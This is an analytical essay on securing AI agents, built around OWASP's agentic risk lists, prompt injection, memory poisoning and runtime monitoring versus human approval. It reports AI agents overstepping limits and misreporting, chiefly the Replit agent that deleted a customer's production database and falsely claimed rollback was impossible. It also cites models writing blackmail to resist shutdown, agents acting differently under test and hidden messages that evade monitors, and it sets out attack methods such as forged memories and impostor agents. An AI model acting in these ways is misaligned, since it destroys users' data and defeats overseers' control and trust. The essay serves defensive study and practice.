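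In Berenstein's commercial example of the problem, an attacker repeatedly feeds false flight prices to an AI travel agent until it stores them as fact. The agent then approves bookings at inflated rates. A spending limit would cap the loss but would not reveal that the stored prices were false.

Sotiropoulos recommends isolating an agent's memory, encrypting it and validating entries before the agent stores them. Isolation looks the most dependable, because it keeps text from one customer's session out of another's. Encryption protects against someone who breaks into the store, but not against a false entry the agent wrote itself. Validation is easy when there is a reliable source to check against, as with a price, but hard for a sentence about a customer's preferences.

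Stored memories are much easier to correct than what a model learned in fine-tuning, though he doesn't develop this side of the comparison. They are usually text or records, so an operator can read them and delete a bad one. That only helps if the operator records where each entry came from.

### Excessive agency moves up the LLM list

OWASP had described much of this before the Agentic Top 10 existed. Its first LLM Top 10, in 2023, ranked excessive agency eighth. The *LLM08* entry attributes the problem to too much functionality, permission or autonomy, and its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant's plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email tricks the assistant into sending spam. The example is close to the EchoLeak variant that Sotiropoulos showed NIST more than two years later.

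In this entry, OWASP proposes a plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. Elsewhere it advises developers to have the receiving system check whether an action is allowed, instead of leaving that to the model.

Excessive agency rose to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure rank above it. The 2026 ranking was the first to use incident data. Constantin reports that 6,639 recorded incidents made up a quarter of the weighting and practitioners' judgement made up the rest.

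Michael Bargury of Zenity says in the project's release about the new edition (OWASP, 2026) that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. His company has a commercial interest in that finding. The method also changed between editions, and a rank shows only how a risk compares with nine others. The rise in rank is fair evidence that practitioners now worry more about what agents can do, but it doesn't measure how much more often agents do harm.

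The advice has changed far less than the ranking. According to Constantin's summary, Steve Wilson proposed four controls in 2026: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. OWASP's 2023 entry contains nearly all of these controls.

### The complaint that the list doesn't explain how

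In the abstract for the conference talk *Applying the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications to Your AI Agents*, Velida, a software engineer at Microsoft, complains that the guidance "stops at 'what,' not 'how.'" Velida promises to fill the gap with code and infrastructure from a personal health agent. The measures include a separate identity for the agent, with minimal permissions, and "circuit breakers" that stop runaway retries at a cost of one cent instead of $2,000.

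The complaint is fair about advice like "Don't give agents broad privileges" on Sotiropoulos's slides, which is correct but leaves developers to work out the particular database roles and token settings. It is less fair to OWASP's work as a whole, because each entry in the list comes with prevention tips and attack scenarios. OWASP also already offered FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable application for practice, and a practical guide to securing agents. At the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues promised more code samples and the Adoption Challenge. AI Cyber also points readers to a 90-day plan.

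OWASP's November 2026 guide covers system architecture, identity, access controls and testing. It answers Velida more directly than the challenge does, though it came eleven months after the list. The challenge's certification can show that a company has adopted the recommended controls, but the launch post includes no data on whether those controls reduce successful attacks.

### Prompt injection without a fix

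Ariel Fogel raised a deeper problem in June 2026, which is that prompt injection has no reliable fix. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP also concedes this in its new LLM list, which advises designers to assume that the model will be fooled.

This weakens the first control on Sotiropoulos's slide, hardening inputs with "intent firewalls", prompt sanitisation and signed goals. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed the email. Ravia explains that detection is inherently difficult because the instructions could pass for a request to the human recipient. Such filters can still block crude attacks, but having one isn't a reason for a company to give an agent more access.

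The same difficulty strengthens the case for Sotiropoulos's other controls, because a read-only login stops an agent from changing data even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. According to Infosecurity Europe, Fogel himself urged security teams to move from prevention alone to containment, including strictly managing identities to limit what a compromised agent can do. His objection therefore changes the priorities within Sotiropoulos's advice more than the advice itself.

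Narrow permissions don't remove the risk, because an agent needs some access to be useful. The insurer's claims agent must be able to update claims, and its permissions can't separate an update the insurer wants from one prompted by a forged letter. OWASP addresses this with a second principle, "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Eva Benn of Microsoft, a contributor to the list, told AI Cyber that an agent with minimal permissions can still be dangerous if it handles critical transactions without oversight. The insurer could let its agent draft every update but require a person to approve any payment above a set sum. This would protect the largest payments, but staff would have to do some of the work the insurer bought the agent to do.

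## Supervising agents while they run

Permissions cannot separate a genuine request from a forged one, so companies often keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves an agent's riskier actions. Sotiropoulos recommended this in 2023, but by June 2026 he was telling security teams to plan for a "human on the loop", who supervises the agents and can step in but does not approve each action. Runtime monitoring software, which tracks and restricts what a system does while it operates, would do most of the watching.

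### From approving actions to supervising them

In their August 2023 article, Sotiropoulos and Wilson called human review of a model's output "an effective defence" against prompt injection and careless output handling. Their example was generated code, which a developer can read before running it. They also wanted people to check output for falsehoods, but noted that humans tend to trust what computers tell them. A reviewer who trusts the computer will miss some of its mistakes.

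In the January 2026 slides, Sotiropoulos still recommends "per-action approval" as a way to constrain agents, but he lists "Scaling Human Oversight" among the new problems that agents bring. ASI09 in the Agentic Top 10 covers a related problem, people trusting agents too much.

In an interview with Infosecurity Magazine shortly before OWASP's June summit in London, Sotiropoulos warned that systems of several agents can break the assumption that a person validates every action. He said defenders should plan for human supervision backed by software that checks each agent against policy. In 2023 he had been writing mainly about chatbots and plugins. Agents are harder to supervise than chatbots because an agent may take many steps before anyone has finished reading about the first.

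Others have moved in the same direction. Infosecurity Europe reports that, at the June summit, Ariel Fogel called for live monitoring of agents' behaviour and mechanisms to stop them in real time, and Lloyds said it was investing heavily in observing its agents as they run. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) drew on the Black Hat conference in August. Its summary is milder than its headline, describing human approval as a common measure that "isn't always recommended".

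### Machine speed and cheap drones

Sotiropoulos's argument in the interview has three premises:

- Agents act at machine speed.
- The time needed to exploit a flaw is collapsing, because attackers can use agents too.
- Agents that interact can find new tools and combine them in ways that nobody foresaw at design.

He concludes that defenders must shift their attention from how a team builds an agent to what the agent does while it runs. They would also have to change how they respond to incidents, run adversarial tests and trace blame.

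Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that "agentic AI does to cybersecurity what drones did to kinetic warfare". Armies used to need expensive equipment, but cheap drones made force available to many more people. A swarm of agents, like a swarm of drones, could require "a million responses at a time", which no human can give.

The comparison fits an attacker's agents better than a company's own. A defender can't make an attacking swarm wait for a decision, but the insurer can make its claims agent wait until someone approves a payment. The difficulty is the number of actions to approve, so machine speed is a good argument against approving every action but a weak one against approving a few. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything would take about 83 hours of staff time a day, while approving only the riskiest 1% would take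 50 minutes.

The interview contains no measurements of how fast the time to exploit a flaw is falling. Sotiropoulos points to OpenClaw and NanoClaw, agents that almost anyone can run on their own computer, and expects the makers of the leading models to spread agents further. If he is right about attackers, defenders need automated responses to attacks, but that doesn't settle whether a person should approve an agent's refunds.

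The premise that agents can behave in unforeseen ways best supports runtime monitoring, because it would hold even if agents were slow. If nobody can predict how agents will combine their tools, testing before release cannot be enough.

### The multi-agent paper

Most of the evidence for that premise is in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), a survey revised in April 2026. Sotiropoulos is one of the revised version's 24 authors but is not credited with a major contribution, so the survey is better evidence of what he endorses than of ideas he came up with himself.

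The paper mainly argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. In one experiment it describes, Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had bypassed. They gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and the weaker model the openly malicious parts. Together, the models produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either alone. Testing each model separately would have missed most of this danger.

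Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also report evidence that software has to enforce rules while agents run. Syrnikov and colleagues found that, in simulated markets, telling agents in their prompts not to collude on prices had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when a separate program checked the agents' actions against fixed rules and penalised violations.

The paper also describes a limit of monitoring that doesn't come up in the interview. Agents can hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, and with some methods the result is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text, so a monitor that only reads the messages cannot find them. The paper therefore warns against relying on detection alone and recommends limits on permissions, resources and shared data that cap the damage even if nobody notices the attack. This makes the preventive controls in Sotiropoulos's slides more important,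 although in the interview he emphasized watching agents run.

Many of these threats are forecasts. The paper describes attacks that multi-agent systems make possible but that are "not yet widely observed in practice". The price collusion did occur, but only in simulated markets.

Multi-agent security is the first topic for the Agentic Research Council, which OWASP launched at the London summit. Sotiropoulos said the Agentic Security Initiative had concentrated on practitioners and that its exchanges with researchers had been ad hoc. The council is meant to organise these exchanges by keeping a public list of research topics, convening working groups, sponsoring PhD work and turning findings into guidance and tools. The council is a sensible response to the paper, which leaves many of its problems open. But when Sotiropoulos gave the interview, the council's members had not yet agreed how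 to work.

### A false alert among defensive agents

ASI07, insecure communication between agents, covers systems whose agents exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether anyone has changed it. In the example on the slide, an attacker registers a fake agent with a description copied from a genuine one. Other agents accept the fake and send it messages, which lets the attacker intercept or alter privileged instructions.

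Sotiropoulos recommends signed messages and mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) adds alerts for unsigned or replayed messages and a register of which agents may message each other. The register is needed because a signature is little use if the system accepts a key from any new agent.

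ASI08, cascading failures, can happen even when every agent is genuine. In Sotiropoulos's example, a company uses several agents to defend its network. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone planted a false alert. The agents that receive the alert trust it and follow their automated response plans, shutting down services and cutting off parts of the network. The company suffers an outage even though the coordinated attack never happened.

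His slides list several controls for detecting trouble and limiting its spread, and they would have quite different effects here.

| Control | What it does | Effect on the false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with provenance | Record each action and the source of the information behind it | Let staff trace the shutdowns back to one alert, probably after the damage |
| Drift alerts | Flag changes in behaviour, unexpected tool use and new communication partners | May flag the burst of shutdowns once it has begun |
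| Signed messages and mutual authentication | Show who sent a message and that nobody altered it | Block an impostor's alert but not a genuine agent's mistake |
| Rate limits | Cap how much an agent can do in a given time | Slow the shutdowns so that staff can intervene |
| Segmentation | Confines each agent to one part of the system | Keeps the outage from spreading to other parts |

Rate limits and segmentation are the most dependable of these because they work even if nobody realises the alert is false. But they would also slow the response to a real attack, which is the case Sotiropoulos worries about most in the interview. One compromise would be to let an agent isolate part of the network for a few minutes and require a person to extend the isolation.

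The cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) describe several weaknesses of logs in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agents produce logs so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find, and some tools act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. An attacker who misuses a trusted agent also leaves records that look legitimate. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

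### The person who approves the payment

In the example for ASI09, an attacker has poisoned an entry in Copilot's memory, so Copilot wrongly tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". The worker approves the fraudulent payment.

The company had a human in the loop, but the worker's only evidence came from the agent. A second approver who read the same message would have helped very little. The worker needed evidence the agent could not influence, such as the original invoice or a call to the supplier on a known number.

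Supervising from outside the loop reduces the number of decisions people make, but it doesn't remove this weakness. A supervisor also relies on what the software displays, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that people who oversee AI tools often suffer from alert fatigue or trust the tool too much. Someone who sees hundreds of warnings a day may dismiss an important one.

### What happened at Replit

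ASI10 covers rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose because of repeated injections, gradual changes in behaviour or a compromised component. The slide's example is the Replit coding agent. Sotiropoulos writes that it hallucinated a maintenance task and deleted "Replit's production database". He adds that, according to Replit's chief executive, the agent then "hid it and lied about it" and carried on as if nothing were wrong.

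Reports from July 2025 differ on several points. The database belonged to a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin. In a post quoted in SFist (2025), he said that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The confusion over whose database it was may come from a post by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. He said the agent had deleted data from "the production database" but did not say who owned it.

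The quotation about lying also seems to have the wrong source. In the posts quoted by SFist and Fortune (2025), Masad calls the deletion "unacceptable" and lists fixes, but he doesn't accuse the agent of lying. Lemkin raised that suspicion after the agent told him he couldn't restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, and he then restored it. According to Fortune, he thought the agent might have fabricated its answer or might not have known what recovery options existed. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote simply that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

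Tom's Hardware reports that the agent apparently tried to cover up what it had done but, when pushed, admitted running database commands without permission and destroying the production data. It is therefore also misleading to say that the agent carried on as if everything were correct. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without a reliable record of why it acted.

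SFist reports that Replit's agent had ignored Lemkin's instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Nothing in the software made the agent wait for his approval. Replit's fixes included separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These limit what the agent can damage or make the damage easier to undo. A monitor that raised the alarm after the deletion could not have prevented it, so the incident supports preventive controls more than runtime monitoring.

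### "Not a Terminator Movie"

Sotiropoulos follows the Replit slide with one headed "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie". He attributes such behaviour to over-optimisation, meaning that training has pushed a model too hard towards a measured goal. He cites an OpenAI paper that, by his summary, shows that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. On this view, the Replit agent may not have intended to deceive Lemkin when it told him that rollback was impossible. Its training could have favoured a confident answer over admitting that it didn't know.

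That reading of the Replit case is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything that people call deception. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also attribute some of it to optimisation, since agents tuned to do well on tests may behave differently when they appear to be under test. But they say some AI systems have also shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. The multi-agent paper cites experiments by Anthropic in which models wrote blackmail messages when faced with a simulated shutdown. Sotiropoulos co-signed that paper three months after he gave the NIST talk.

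Over-optimisation could be the cause in these cases too. A model that has learned to pursue a goal too hard may learn to mislead people who stand in its way, and this can still do harm whatever the cause. The "Terminator" remark is fair as a warning against imagining a machine with human malice, but it would be bad advice if practitioners took it to mean that misleading reports are always honest mistakes.

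Honest mistakes will often show up if staff ask the agent to explain itself or test it again, but an agent that behaves differently under observation may pass both checks. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs, and setting alerts for any mismatch between what the agent says it intends and what it does. Sotiropoulos's advice to treat anomalies "like insider threats" is consistent with this, because a company investigating an employee wouldn't rely on the employee's account of events.

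### Actions that nobody can undo

One objection to supervising from outside the loop is that some actions finish before a supervisor can react. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but it can't make leaked data secret again. Cancelling a stolen password only prevents further misuse.

The agencies' guidance, announced on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), is more cautious than Sotiropoulos was in the interview. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether some repetitive work needs doing at all. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, including resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Organisations can give an agent more autonomy in stages as they learn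 how it behaves.

Like Sotiropoulos, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for continuous runtime monitoring. They also warn that agents can outpace the people watching them, and their reading list includes both the Agentic Top 10 and his UK implementation guide. They disagree with him mainly over how much choice companies have. The agencies assume that an organisation can hold back until security practices mature, while Sotiropoulos expects agents to spread quickly regardless of the guidance. He may well be right about the market, but a particular hospital or power company doesn't have to adopt agents just because others do.

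A company can answer part of the objection by matching oversight to risk, requiring approval for actions that are serious or hard to reverse and monitoring the rest. Sotiropoulos's own work supports this approach. OWASP's June maturity grid requires human approval of high-impact decisions, and the multi-agent paper uses reversibility to determine where approval is needed and what an agent should never do alone.

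This approach only works if the company can recognise a dangerous action in advance, which is difficult when the harm comes from several actions combined. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve any payment above £5,000, and an attacker submits 200 forged claims for £4,900 each. No payment reaches the threshold, but the insurer could lose £980,000. Monitoring total payments could catch this, and so could a daily cap on the agent's payouts. The cap is safer because it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising fraud.

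A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its monitors and approval steps. They also recommend that an uncertain agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person. Stopping does little harm if the agent sorts claims, but if it defends a network under attack, stopping may be as harmful as acting wrongly, and a person may not have time to decide whether it should act. Companies need to decide in advance how much such an agent may shut down by itself, and rehearse how they would reverse a shutdown.
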